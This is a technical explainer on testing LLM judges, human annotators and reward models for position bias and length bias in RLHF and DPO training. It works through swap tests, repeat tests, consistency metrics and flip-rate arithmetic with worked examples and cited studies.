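# Testing reward and preference signals for position bias and length bias

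## Preference signals and the two biases

Developers shape a language model's answers largely through comparisons. A preference source, which can be a person or another model, compares two answers to the same prompt and decides which is better. A training procedure then makes the language model more likely to write answers like the preferred one. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although the feedback now often comes from language models and some of the procedures don't use reinforcement learning.

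A preference source can prefer an answer for reasons unrelated to its quality. Position bias is a tendency to prefer the answer in a given slot, first or second, regardless of its content. Length bias is a tendency to prefer longer (or shorter) answers more than their quality warrants. Neither bias has to be large to matter, because *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) warns that the training loop can amplify even small systematic scoring biases.

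### From a verdict to a training signal

Each preference comparison consists of a prompt, two answers and a judgment of which answer is better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, for which human contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. The researchers split each ranking into pairs, so nine answers gave 36 comparisons. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the label depended on who gave it in more than a quarter of comparisons.

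One way to use such labels is to fit a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a single answer and returns a number. The usual bridge from verdicts to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives the probability that answer $y_1$ beats answer $y_2$ on prompt $x$ as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

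where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. With $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss on a single comparison is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Suppose a half-trained reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.4. The difference of 0.8 translates into a 69% chance that A wins. If the label favours A, the loss is 0.37 (in natural logarithms), and its slope with respect to the score difference has a magnitude of 0.31. If the label favours B, the loss is 1.17 and the slope has a magnitude of 0.69. A label that contradicts the current ranking therefore has more than twice as strong an effect on the training update as one that confirms it. The effect is the same whether the label favours B because of its quality or because of the position in which it was shown.

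The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to both leaves it unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences and notes that the fitted reward represents whatever aspects of the response the annotator or feedback system was using. If the annotators tended to prefer long answers, length becomes part of the reward.

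With a reward model in hand, developers can turn to reinforcement learning. The language model $\pi$ writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The second term penalizes drift from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model as it was before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty keeps the language model's output close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

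Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. At the optimum of the objective above, the reward of an answer equals $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in a comparison, since only differences count. Putting what remains into the Bradley-Terry loss gives the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

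$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Each update makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, and it is largest when the model currently ranks the rejected answer higher. There is no separate reward model to test before training the language model, so an audit has to examine the source of the labels.

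Reinforcement learning can also take its reward directly from an LLM judge, a language model prompted or trained to evaluate answers. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) is a well-documented case. The model being trained writes 16 answers to each prompt. Comparing every pair would take 120 calls to the judge, so the developers arrange the answers in a circle and compare each one only with the next, which takes 16 calls. Each answer appears once in each position, and its base reward is the average of its two scores. A fixed bonus for the first position would therefore raise all 16 base rewards equally. However, this method can't measure the size of that bonus, because no pair is judged in both orders.

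*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same kind of reward but has the judge compare every pair of answers to a prompt. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops conventional reward models on tasks whose results are hard to verify. Instead, the model being trained evaluates answers itself, guided by rubrics.

### People, pairwise judges and scalar reward models

For an audit, a source's input matters more than its output. Human annotators normally see the candidate answers together, with one placed first on the page or screen. The prompt for a pairwise LLM judge likewise contains the user's request, one answer and then the other. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) includes a typical instruction to return "A" if the first response is better and "B" if the second is. A scalar reward model scores each answer without the other in its input.

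A judge can give each answer its own score, as a scalar reward model does, and still have seen more than one answer. NVIDIA's judge scores each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5, but it reads both answers first, so their order can affect both scores. Wang and colleagues also produce a single number per answer, but they do it by having a judge compare the answer with a reference answer in both orders and averaging the two probabilities, so the score still comes from pairwise judging. An LLM judge can also score an answer without seeing another. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of LLM judges, calls this pointwise judging and separates it from pairwise judging. An audit can treat a pointwise LLM judge as a scalar reward model.

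The sources are not independent. NVIDIA trained its judge partly on human preference data, and scalar reward models have traditionally learned from human labels. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), reviewing earlier work, reports that longer answers are over-represented among the chosen ones in preference datasets, so a reward model can learn to treat length as a stand-in for quality. The same review notes that LLM judges have a different verbosity bias from human annotators, so replacing people with a judge may change the bias without removing it.

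### What the two biases look like

Position bias is easiest to see when two answers are close in quality. Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt and gets two equally useful answers, one recommending salt and cold water and the other dish soap and hydrogen peroxide. A judge picks the salt answer when it comes first and the peroxide answer when that one comes first. The two verdicts contradict each other, and both favor the answer shown first.

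Position bias can favour either slot, though in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judge models, the judges on average favoured the first slot on every criterion and in every language. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality. An audit made up of pairs with a large quality gap would therefore underestimate a judge's bias on close pairs.

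As an example of length bias, suppose a user asks what year the Berlin Wall fell. One answer gives the year, 1989. The other gives the same year after 150 words on the Cold War, which the user did not ask about. A judge picks the long answer in both orders. Its verdicts are consistent, but they are wrong if the user wanted a date. A judge that marked down a necessary explanation for being long would have the opposite length bias.

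### Which test applies to which source

Suppose a team wants to train on an LLM judge's labels and first audits the judge on 400 answer pairs. It can run three tests. In a swap test, the team asks for a verdict on each pair in both orders, 800 verdicts in all, and compares the two verdicts for each pair. In a repeat test, it asks again in the same order to measure how much the verdicts vary at random. In a length-exchange test, it prepares a short and a long version of each answer, then switches which answer in the pair is long. How much the team can learn from each test depends on the kind of source that produces the labels.

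| Preference source | Swap test | Repeat test | Length-exchange test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Pairwise LLM judge | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Scalar reward model | Passes by construction; uninformative | Uninformative if the same text always gets the same score; applies to a pointwise LLM judge whose scores vary | Applies, by comparing the scores of the versions |

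The scalar reward model passes the swap test because it scores each answer separately, using only the prompt and that answer. In the earlier example, answer A scored 1.2 and answer B scored 0.4, so A wins whichever answer is listed first. Passing is therefore no evidence that the model judges answers well. A rule that awarded one point per word would also pass, even though it ranks answers only by length.

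Scalar reward models have length bias in practice. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on grade-school mathematics problems. They paired an incorrect answer with a correct answer that was either concise (171 words on average) or padded to about 477 words, and checked whether the model scored the correct answer higher. Length had a statistically significant effect on all five models. An older model gave padded answers higher scores. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to discourage verbosity, gave them lower scores and could rate a concise wrong answer above a long correct one.

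The same paper reports position bias in all five reward models, but Fein and colleagues use the term in a different sense, so the finding does not contradict the table. They varied where the correct option appeared in a list inside the text being scored, for instance at A or at D in a multiple-choice question. This tests whether the score depends on the order of material within the text, which swapping two candidate answers would not test.

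A scalar reward model can also inherit position bias from its training labels, even though its input doesn't include the order in which responses were shown. If annotators or a judge favoured the first response when they labelled the data, some of the labels the model learned from are wrong. The right target for the swap test is therefore the annotators or judge that produced the labels.

### Why length is a different kind of problem

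Whoever sets up a comparison decides which answer comes first, and the order doesn't change the quality of either answer. Any effect of position on the verdict is therefore error. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already accounted for this by randomising the order of the samples before human labelers compared two models. Randomising keeps position from systematically helping one model, though position may still have influenced individual verdicts.

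Length is a property of the answer itself and is sometimes related to its quality. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that thorough explanations with supporting evidence typically earn higher ratings than brief, vague ones, and that some users explicitly ask for detail. A judge that ignored such differences would be worse. The error is only the part of the preference for length that the quality of the answers does not explain.

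When better outputs are also usually longer, a judge's accuracy can't show whether it is assessing quality or favoring length. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people compared outputs constructed to differ in quality. Always picking the longer output would have identified the better one in 99.3% of the comparisons, while the human judges identified it in 66.9%.

Unlike length bias, position bias has a natural zero. If every pair appears in both orders and 60% of the verdicts go to the first slot, the ten points above 50% are error, regardless of the answers' quality. If 60% of the verdicts go to the longer answer, the figure could reflect a bias towards length, good judgment, or even a bias against length, depending on how often the longer answer was better. Measuring length bias therefore requires a separate estimate of how often the longer answer was better.

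Researchers have used different methods to separate length bias from a preference for better answers. Fein and colleagues hold correctness fixed and vary the wording around it, which works for mathematics but is harder for essays. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) takes a judge's accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is the right choice and subtracts its accuracy on pairs where the shorter one is, so the result depends on the labels being right. *PRIMEAPE* compares judges with human annotators. GPT-4o-mini favours longer responses by 11.3 points more than the annotators do, and Phi-4-mini by 2.0 points less. A judge that scored zero would still have whatever length bias the annotators have.

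## Running the swap test and reading its results

A swap test needs no correct answers, because it compares the judge's verdicts only with each other.

### The procedure

The team first draws 400 prompts, each with two answers from the model in training, from the planned training data it intends to label. Pairs from a public benchmark would be easier to get, but the two answers in each pair might differ more in quality, which lowers the flip rate.

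Next, the team fixes every part of the query except the order of the answers: the wording of the judging prompt, the answer labels, the sampling settings, and whether the judge may declare a tie. It also decides how to handle replies that contain no readable verdict. *When the Judge Acts* (Seo, 2026), an audit of models that choose among generated images, set such rules before its main run. It allowed one retry with identical inputs after a software failure, but recorded unreadable replies as abstentions without retrying. Without a rule like this, an auditor could keep resampling until the judge's figures looked better.

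The team then sends each pair to the judge twice, in separate conversations so that the first verdict can't influence the second. One query puts answer X before answer Y, and the other reverses the order. The names X and Y distinguish the answers from the labels "A" and "B" that the judge sees.

The judge replies with a label, so the team has to map each reply back to an answer. A reply of "A" means X in one query and Y in the other. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) expresses the check as a formula. Let $J(q, X, Y)$ be the verdict on question $q$ with X first, and code it as $+1$ if the first slot wins, $-1$ if the second slot wins and $0$ for a tie. A pair is consistent when

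$$J(q, X, Y) = -J(q, Y, X).$$

The minus sign accounts for the swap, because an answer that wins both times wins once from each slot. The team can now sort every pair into a group.

| Verdict with X first | Verdict with Y first | Winners after mapping | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First slot | Second slot | X, X | Same winner |
| Second slot | First slot | Y, Y | Same winner |
| First slot | First slot | X, Y | First slot twice |
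| Second slot | Second slot | Y, X | Second slot twice |
| A tie or an unreadable reply in at least one order | | | Tie or invalid |

### Why swapping exposes the bias

A simple threshold model explains which pairs change winner. Let $d$ be the quality gap as the judge perceives it, meaning the quality of the answer in the first slot minus the quality of the answer in the second. Let $b$ be the pull of the first slot, which is negative for a judge that leans towards the second. The judge picks the first answer when

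$$d + b > 0.$$

Swapping the answers reverses the sign of $d$, the gap between them, but doesn't change $b$, the pull of the slot. Suppose X is better than Y by 0.3 and the pull is 0.5. With X first, the sum is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, so X wins. With Y first, the sum is −0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2, so Y wins. If X were better by 0.8, the two sums would be 1.3 and −0.3, and X would win both times. Setting aside exact equality, the verdict flips if and only if $|d| < |b|$.

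The flip rate therefore depends on how close the pairs are as well as on the judge. With a pull of 0.5 and gaps spread evenly from −2 to 2, the verdict flips for gaps between −0.5 and 0.5, which is 25% of pairs. The same judge would flip on 50% of pairs if the gaps ran from −1 to 1, and on 12.5% if they ran from −4 to 4. A flip rate from one dataset applies to another only if the pairs in both are about equally close.

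Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, found a difference of this kind with real answers. They had GPT-4 compare answers from Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, with answers from ChatGPT and Alpaca-13B on the same 80 questions. Swapping the order changed the result on 46.3% of questions against ChatGPT and 5.0% against Alpaca-13B, whose answers differed much more in quality from Vicuna's. The paper suggests that the bias wasn't strong enough to overturn a large difference, which matches the threshold model. Order also had a large effect on pairs whose scores were no more than one point apart on a ten-point scale, and little effect on pairs at least three points apart.

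Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, report the same relationship across 15 judges, but their evidence is weaker than it looks because part of the relationship comes from how they measure the quality gap. They estimate the gap from how far a model's win rate is from one half, and they count inconsistent pairs as ties when they calculate that win rate. If every verdict flipped, the win rate would be exactly one half and the estimated gap would be zero, however different the answers really were. Only a consistent judge can produce a large estimated gap. The comparison between ChatGPT and Alpaca doesn't have this problem.

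The model also explains why the swap test misses length bias. A preference for longer answers moves with the longer answer when it changes slots, so it is part of $d$. It can even lower the flip rate. Suppose two answers are equally good, one is much longer, and the slot pull is 0.5. For a judge with no length bias, the gap is 0, so the slot pull decides and the choice flips when the answers are swapped. For a judge that adds 1 for the extra length, the gap is 1, so it picks the long answer in both orders and looks more reliable on this pair because of its additional bias.

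The model assumes that the pull $b$ is the same on every pair, which would make all the flips go in the same direction. Real audits usually find some in each direction, and Shi and colleagues found that the preferred slot could vary widely between tasks even for a single judge. It is more realistic to let $b$ vary from pair to pair and to add some random variation in the verdicts, which a repeat test can measure.

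### Reading the 400-pair audit

Suppose the audit of the LLM judge gives these results, with no ties and no unreadable replies:

| Group | Pairs | Verdicts for the first slot | Verdicts for the second slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 320 | 320 | 320 |
| First slot twice | 60 | 120 | 0 |
| Second slot twice | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 400 | 440 | 360 |

The judge chose the same winner on 320 of 400 pairs, so its consistency is 80% and its flip rate is 20%. Each consistent pair gives one verdict to each slot. The other 80 pairs give 120 verdicts to the first slot and 40 to the second. In total, 440 of 800 verdicts, or 55%, go to the first slot, so the net slot preference is 5 percentage points.

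*Reliability without Validity* (2026) treats the flip rate as an item-level measure that complements the aggregate measure of position bias. If 40 of the 80 flipped pairs had gone to the first slot twice and the other 40 to the second slot twice, the first slot would have received 320 + 80 = 400 of the 800 verdicts. The net preference would be zero, but the flip rate would still be 20%. A team that looked only at the net preference would conclude that order didn't matter, even though order decided the winner in one pair out of five.

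Without ties, the net preference sets a minimum for the flip rate. Let $C$ be the number of pairs with the same winner, $F$ the number that go to the first slot twice, $S$ the number that go to the second slot twice, and $n = C + F + S$. The net slot preference $p$ and the flip rate $f$ are

$$p = \frac{C + 2F}{2n} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{F - S}{2n}, \qquad f = \frac{F + S}{n}.$$

The difference between $F$ and $S$ can't be larger than their sum, so

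$$f \geq 2|p|.$$

So a net preference of 5 points guarantees a flip rate of at least 10%. The judge in the example flips twice that often because some of its flips favor the second slot and cancel out some that favor the first. If all 80 flips had favored the first slot, the net preference would have been 10 points, half the flip rate.

This bound is useful when a paper reports win rates for each order but no flip rate. The difference between an answer's win rate in the first slot and its win rate in the second equals $(F - S)/n$, or twice the net preference. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of Vicuna with ChatGPT, GPT-4 picked Vicuna's answer 51.3% of the time when it came first and 23.8% of the time when it came second, so the result must have changed on at least 27.5% of questions. The actual figure was 46.3%, because some verdicts moved in the opposite direction and others moved to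 or from a tie.

### Published measures of order sensitivity

Researchers use different names for quantities calculated from the same few counts. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) report four shares for each judge: consistent, biased toward first, biased toward second, and error, which means the output had the wrong format. For the running example, these shares would be 80%, 15%, 5% and 0%. This format is the most useful because readers can calculate both the flip rate and the net preference from it.

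Wang and colleagues define the conflict rate as the share of pairs whose result (win, tie or lose) changes between the two orders. It is 20% in the running example. When there are no ties or errors, the conflict rate is one minus consistency, so it equals the flip rate.

Shi and colleagues use two measures. Position consistency is the share of valid evaluations in which the same answer wins in both orders, 80% in the example. Preference fairness describes the direction of the bias, and its definition takes more work. It starts from

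$$PF_{\text{raw}} = S \cdot \frac{S}{F+S} - F \cdot \frac{F}{F+S}.$$

With 60 pairs for the first slot and 20 for the second, the raw score is 20 × 0.25 − 60 × 0.75 = −40. The score is then rescaled to range from −1, for a judge that always picks the first slot, to 1, for a judge that always picks the second. With 400 pairs, the raw extremes are −400 and 400, so the example's rescaled score is −0.10.

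The numerator of the preference fairness formula, $S^2 - F^2$, factors into $(S - F)(S + F)$, so the raw score is $S - F$. Dividing by the number of pairs gives $(S - F)/n$, which is the net slot preference multiplied by −2. Preference fairness therefore adds no information to the two bias shares that Zheng and colleagues had already reported, whose difference is 5% − 15% = −10%. A score of zero doesn't show that a judge ignores order, since the even split of 40 and 40 would score zero.

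Some earlier work instead divided the number of flips in each direction by the number of inconsistent pairs. In the example, 75% of the flips favour the first slot and 25% the second. Shi and colleagues object that this penalises highly consistent judges too heavily. The objection is sound, because a judge with only four flips in 400 pairs, three to the first slot and one to the second, would have the same 75–25 split.

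*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) combines order sensitivity and correctness in one measure, consistent accuracy, which is the share of pairs on which the judge identifies the better answer in both orders. Unlike the other measures, it requires pairs with known correct answers.

| Measure | Calculation | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (Zheng and colleagues) | Same winner, divided by all pairs | 80% |
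| Conflict rate (Wang and colleagues) | Changed result, divided by all pairs | 20% |
| Position consistency (Shi and colleagues) | Same winner, divided by valid pairs | 80% |
| Preference fairness (Shi and colleagues) | Second slot twice minus first slot twice, divided by all pairs | −0.10 |
| Net slot preference | First slot twice minus second slot twice, divided by twice the number of pairs | 5 points |
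| Consistent accuracy (*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*) | Right in both orders, divided by all pairs | Needs correct answers |

Metrics with similar names can measure different things. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) uses "flip rate" for how often verdicts vary over repeated trials of the same question, which is what a repeat test measures. *Language Model Council* (2024) measures consistency between orders, but it collects ten verdicts in each order, half with a slightly reworded prompt, and compares all 100 combinations. Its figure therefore includes some random variation and some sensitivity to wording. The paper also lets judges say that an answer is much better or slightly better, and counts two verdicts as consistent if both favour the same answer, whatever the strength.

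The swap test extends to judges that choose from more than two candidates. Shi and colleagues show the judge three candidates in three orders, so that each appears once in every position. With more than two candidates, the baseline for random choice is below one half. In Seo's audit, which used sets of three or four images, a judge choosing at random would have picked the first image 27.8% of the time.

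### Why average accuracy hides flips

Teams often test a judge on pairs with known correct answers and average its accuracy over the two orders. Every flipped pair then scores exactly one half, because the judge picks the better answer in one order and the worse answer in the other. If $R$ is the share of pairs on which the judge is right in both orders, then without ties

$$\text{average accuracy} = R + \frac{f}{2}.$$

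Consistent accuracy is $R$ alone, so it equals the average accuracy minus half the flip rate. In the running example, the 80 flipped pairs always produce 80 correct verdicts out of 160, however good the judge is. The judge's average accuracy is therefore 10 points higher than its consistent accuracy.

*Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the judge Qwen3.5-9B on a benchmark of generated images. The judge changed its choice on 54.7% of pairs when the order was swapped, although its accuracy was nearly the same in both orders (51.3% and 51.5%). Subtracting half of 54.7% from the average accuracy of 51.4% leaves about 24% of pairs on which the judge was right both times, close to the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each verdict.

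Average accuracy is still a fair estimate of how often a single query in a random order gives the right label. It doesn't show whether the errors come from unstable verdicts or from a stable preference for worse answers, and the two problems need different fixes.

Some audits instead measure position bias by the difference between the accuracies in the two orders. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) does this for judges of generated images and reports that GPT-5 scored 88.7% in the original order and 56.1% in the reverse order, a difference of 32.6 points. The difference also depends on where the better answers were. If the better answer is always first in the original order, the difference equals twice the net slot preference. If it is first in half of the pairs, a strong preference for the first slot helps as often as it hurts, and the difference can be close to zero. The nearly equal accuracies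 that Bai and colleagues found therefore don't rule out a large net preference. Sorting the pairs by slot avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on which answer is better.

### Ties and unreadable verdicts

Allowing ties can change the flip rate even when the pull of the slot stays the same. For example, the judge in the threshold model might declare a tie whenever $d + b$ is between −0.3 and 0.3. With the pull still at 0.5 and the gaps still spread evenly from −2 to 2, the first slot now wins in both orders on only 10% of pairs. On another 30%, it wins in one order and the judge declares a tie in the other. The same response wins in both orders on the remaining 60%.

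Before the judge could declare ties, its flip rate was 25%. With ties allowed, the rate is 10% if only a change of winner counts as a flip, and 40% if a change between a win and a tie also counts. The conflict rate includes both kinds of change. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) separates stable preferences for an answer, repeated preferences for a slot, and "one-sided commits", in which the judge picks a winner in only one order. Reporting one-sided commits separately is safest, because readers can then apply either definition of a flip.

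Ties also affect the net slot preference. If it is calculated as the share of all verdicts that favor the first slot minus one half, a judge that always declares a tie gets −50 points. Counting each tie as half a verdict for each slot fixes this. The net preference in the extended model is then 12.5 points, the same as without ties, so here it is less sensitive to the tie rule than the flip rate is. The bound $f \geq 2|p|$ still holds if one-sided verdicts count as flips. If they don't, the bound fails because the flip rate is 10% and $2|p|$ is 25%.

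With ties allowed, 50% is no longer the consistency that a judge would reach by chance. *mimeo* (2026) points out that the chance level depends on how often the judge uses wins, losses and ties. If a judge ignores the answers and picks the first slot with probability $p_1$, the second with probability $p_2$ and a tie with probability $t$, independently each time, its expected consistency is

$$2p_1p_2 + t^2.$$

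The consistency expected by chance is 50% for a judge that never declares a tie and picks each slot half the time. It falls to 36% if the judge declares ties 20% of the time and splits the rest evenly, and rises to 66% if it declares ties 80% of the time. The judge with 80% ties looks fairly consistent but gives hardly any usable labels, so an audit should report the share of ties alongside the consistency. It should also be careful when comparing benchmarks, since their rules on ties can differ. Shi and colleagues, for example, allowed ties on only one of their two benchmarks.

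The rule for scoring ties can shift accuracy by several points. When Bai and colleagues had the same base model score each image separately on an image-generation benchmark, its accuracy was 59.4% with ties left out and 53.5% with half credit for each tie.

Ties that a judge declares are also different from ties that an auditor assigns later. Zheng and colleagues suggest treating a pair with inconsistent verdicts as a tie when comparing models. That may be sensible for a ranking, but an audit has to count the flips before recording them as ties, or the record won't show them.

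Zheng and colleagues include unreadable replies in the denominator when they calculate consistency, while Shi and colleagues divide by valid evaluations only. If a judge has 300 consistent pairs, 60 flipped pairs and 40 pairs with an unreadable reply, its consistency is 75% by the first method and 83% by the second. Either method can be defended as long as the audit reports the number of unreadable replies, but a judge shouldn't look better because it often fails to give a verdict.

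### Label names and mapping errors

In most judging prompts, the answer in the first slot is also labelled "A", so a judge that favours the letter A produces the same results as one that favours the first slot. Zheng and colleagues checked for this by rerunning their test with the assistants renamed. With the default names, an early Claude model picked the first slot in both orders on 75.0% of pairs and never picked the second slot in both. After the renaming, it picked the first slot in both orders on 11.2% of pairs and the second slot in both on 28.7%. They concluded that the model favoured the name "Assistant A". Renaming the assistants barely changed GPT-4's results.

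A team can separate the slot's pull from the label's pull by running the swap test twice, first with "A" on the first slot and then with "A" on the second. In the threshold model, the total pull is the slot's pull plus the label's pull in the first run, and the slot's pull minus the label's pull in the second. If the totals were 0.5 and −0.1, the slot would account for 0.2 and the label for 0.3, so changing the label names would remove more than half of the original pull. In that audit, Seo used additional experiments to rule out the label letters and the output format as the source of the bias.

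Within each run, the labels have to stay with the slots. If X keeps the label "A" when it moves to the second slot, a preference for "A" helps X in both orders, and the test counts that bias as a consistent preference for X.

Forgetting to map the verdicts back to the answers causes a more obvious error. In the running example, the 320 consistent pairs have a different letter in each order, and the 80 flipped pairs have the same letter twice. A script that checks whether the letters match would report 20% consistency instead of 80%, and would give a perfect score to a judge that always replied "A". Recording which answer was chosen with every verdict, as Seo did with images, prevents the mistake. Including a few pairs in which one answer is plainly wrong also helps, because a competent judge should pick the same answer both times, so its letters should differ.

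### Samples that are easier than the training data

A correctly run audit can still understate the flip rate if its pairs are easier than those in the training data. Suppose a judge flips on 46.3% of close pairs and 5.0% of easy ones, as in the comparisons with ChatGPT and Alpaca. An audit with equal numbers of each would report a flip rate of about 26%. If 80% of the pairs in the training data were close, the rate there would be about 38%.

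Close pairs are likely to be common when one model writes all the answers, as in the training of Nemotron 3 Nano. Zheng and colleagues tested a similar case by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice. They describe the pairs as challenging because even people sometimes couldn't tell the answers apart. Their consistency figures may therefore be too low for a judge that compares answers from a strong model and a weak one, but more realistic for a judge that labels several answers from the same model.

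Making the pairs as close as possible doesn't solve the problem either. In the same study, the judges always declared a tie when the two answers were identical but often changed their verdicts when the answers were merely similar, so a test on exact copies would have missed the bias.

The best sample is a random one from the pairs the team will label. If the team has to use other pairs, it can group them by how close the two responses are in quality, calculate a flip rate for each group, and weight each rate by the group's share of the training data. Human ratings, or another source besides the judge under audit, should determine closeness, because position bias also affects that judge's scores.

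## Separating position bias from random variation

In the running example, swapping the order changed the winner on 80 of 400 pairs. Three things could have caused those flips. The judge may tend to favour one slot. Its verdicts may vary at random, because a language model usually samples its output, so the same prompt can produce different replies. Or the order may matter without favouring either slot overall, helping the answer shown first on some pairs and the answer shown second on others.

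The flip rate alone doesn't show whether the flips come from position bias or random variation. The team also needs to know how often the verdict changes when the order stays the same, and how the flips divide between the two slots.

| Cause | Same pair asked again in the same order | Direction of the flips after a swap |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation | Verdict changes as often as after a swap | About even |
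| Steady slot pull | Verdict changes less often than after a swap | Mostly towards one slot |
| Order sensitivity with no fixed direction | Verdict changes less often than after a swap | About even |

### The repeat test

For the repeat test, the team sends each of the 400 pairs to the judge once more, unchanged, with X first in half of the repeats and Y first in the other half. Suppose 24 of the 400 repeat verdicts (6%) differ from the original verdict for the same order.

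If order made no difference, a swap would be just another repeat, and the flip rate would also be about 6%. So randomness alone would give about 6 of the judge's 20 points of flips. The subtraction is exact on average. For a given pair, let $p_1$ be the probability that X wins when it is shown first, and $p_2$ the probability that it wins when it is shown second. Two independent verdicts in the same order differ with probability $2p_1(1-p_1)$ or $2p_2(1-p_2)$, while a swap produces a flip with probability $p_1(1-p_2) + p_2(1-p_1)$. Expanding the terms gives

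$$\underbrace{p_1(1-p_2) + p_2(1-p_1)}_{\text{flip after a swap}} = \underbrace{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}_{\text{average change on repeat}} + (p_1-p_2)^2.$$

Suppose response X wins 90% of the time when it is shown first and 60% when it is shown second. Two runs in the same order disagree 18% of the time if X is first and 48% if X is second, for an average of 33%. Two runs in opposite orders disagree 42% of the time. The extra 9 percentage points equal the square of the 30-point difference that order makes to X's win rate (0.3² = 0.09).

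In the running example, the extra is 14 points. With 400 pairs in each test, the 95% interval is about 9 to 19 points if the two tests are treated as independent. The extra's expected value can't be negative, and it is zero only if order has no effect on any pair. The extra doesn't show the direction of the effect, because squaring removes the sign.

The repeats have to use the same pairs as the swap test, because random variation is concentrated on close comparisons. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) sent identical queries to four judges ten times at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove random sampling. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user prompts, two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed on 4.9% of comparisons. The rate was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and between 5% and 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On comparisons where Gemini's verdict changed at least once, two runs disagreed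 about 40% of the time, so all the changes came from roughly one comparison in eight.

These rates may be too low because, as Ayyagari points out, the cloud service could sometimes have returned a stored reply instead of running the judge again. A team should turn such caching off. Otherwise, the repeat test will understate the randomness, and the team will attribute too many flips to order after the subtraction.

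Shi and colleagues ran a repeat test alongside their swap test, with three repeats per query at temperature 1. They measured repetition stability, the share of repeats that give the most common choice, averaged over queries. With two possible choices, the three repeats either all agree or split two to one, and in a split, two of the three possible pairs of runs disagree. The repeat rate is therefore twice the difference between 1 and the stability. GPT-4's stability on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, was 0.97, which corresponds to a repeat rate of about 6%. Its verdict flipped on 18% of answer pairs after a swap, so random variation would explain about a third of its flips, although the repeat test covered only a sample of the questions.

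Many published audits have no repeat test. A flip rate above 50% can still rule out random variation as the only cause, because $2p(1-p)$ is never more than 50%. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) applies this ceiling to four judges from different families of open models. Gemma flipped on 78.8% of pairs and Yi on 53.4%, both above the ceiling. Llama flipped on 47.3% and Qwen on 42.1%, which could come from random variation, mild position bias or both.

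Awuni and colleagues consider a judge that ignores the answers and picks the first slot with probability $q$. Its verdict flips with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$ when the answers are swapped, so Gemma's flip rate would correspond to picking the first slot 88% of the time. This interpretation assumes that content has no influence, which the flip rate can't establish. The 50% ceiling is also a weak test. The judge in the running example flips far less than 50% of the time, and only the repeat test shows that order affects its choices.

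### Estimating the slot pull

The threshold model in the previous section had no randomness: the judge picked the first answer whenever $d + b$ was positive. A noisy version replaces the threshold with a probability,

$$P(\text{first answer wins}) = \sigma(d + b),$$

where $d$ is again the perceived quality gap, $b$ is the slot pull and $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. Both quantities are now in log-odds. With equally good answers, a pull of zero gives each slot a 50% chance, and a pull of 1 gives the first slot 73%.

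The team doesn't know $d$ for any pair, but it can estimate $b$ anyway. Let $d$ be the gap when X is first, so that it becomes $-d$ when Y is first. If the two verdicts are independent, the probabilities of the two kinds of flip are

$$P(\text{first slot twice}) = \sigma(d+b)\,\sigma(-d+b),$$
$$P(\text{second slot twice}) = \sigma(-d-b)\,\sigma(d-b).$$

For any $z$, the ratio $\sigma(z)/\sigma(-z)$ equals $e^z$. Dividing the first line by the second therefore gives

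$$\frac{P(\text{first slot twice})}{P(\text{second slot twice})} = e^{d+b} \cdot e^{-d+b} = e^{2b}.$$

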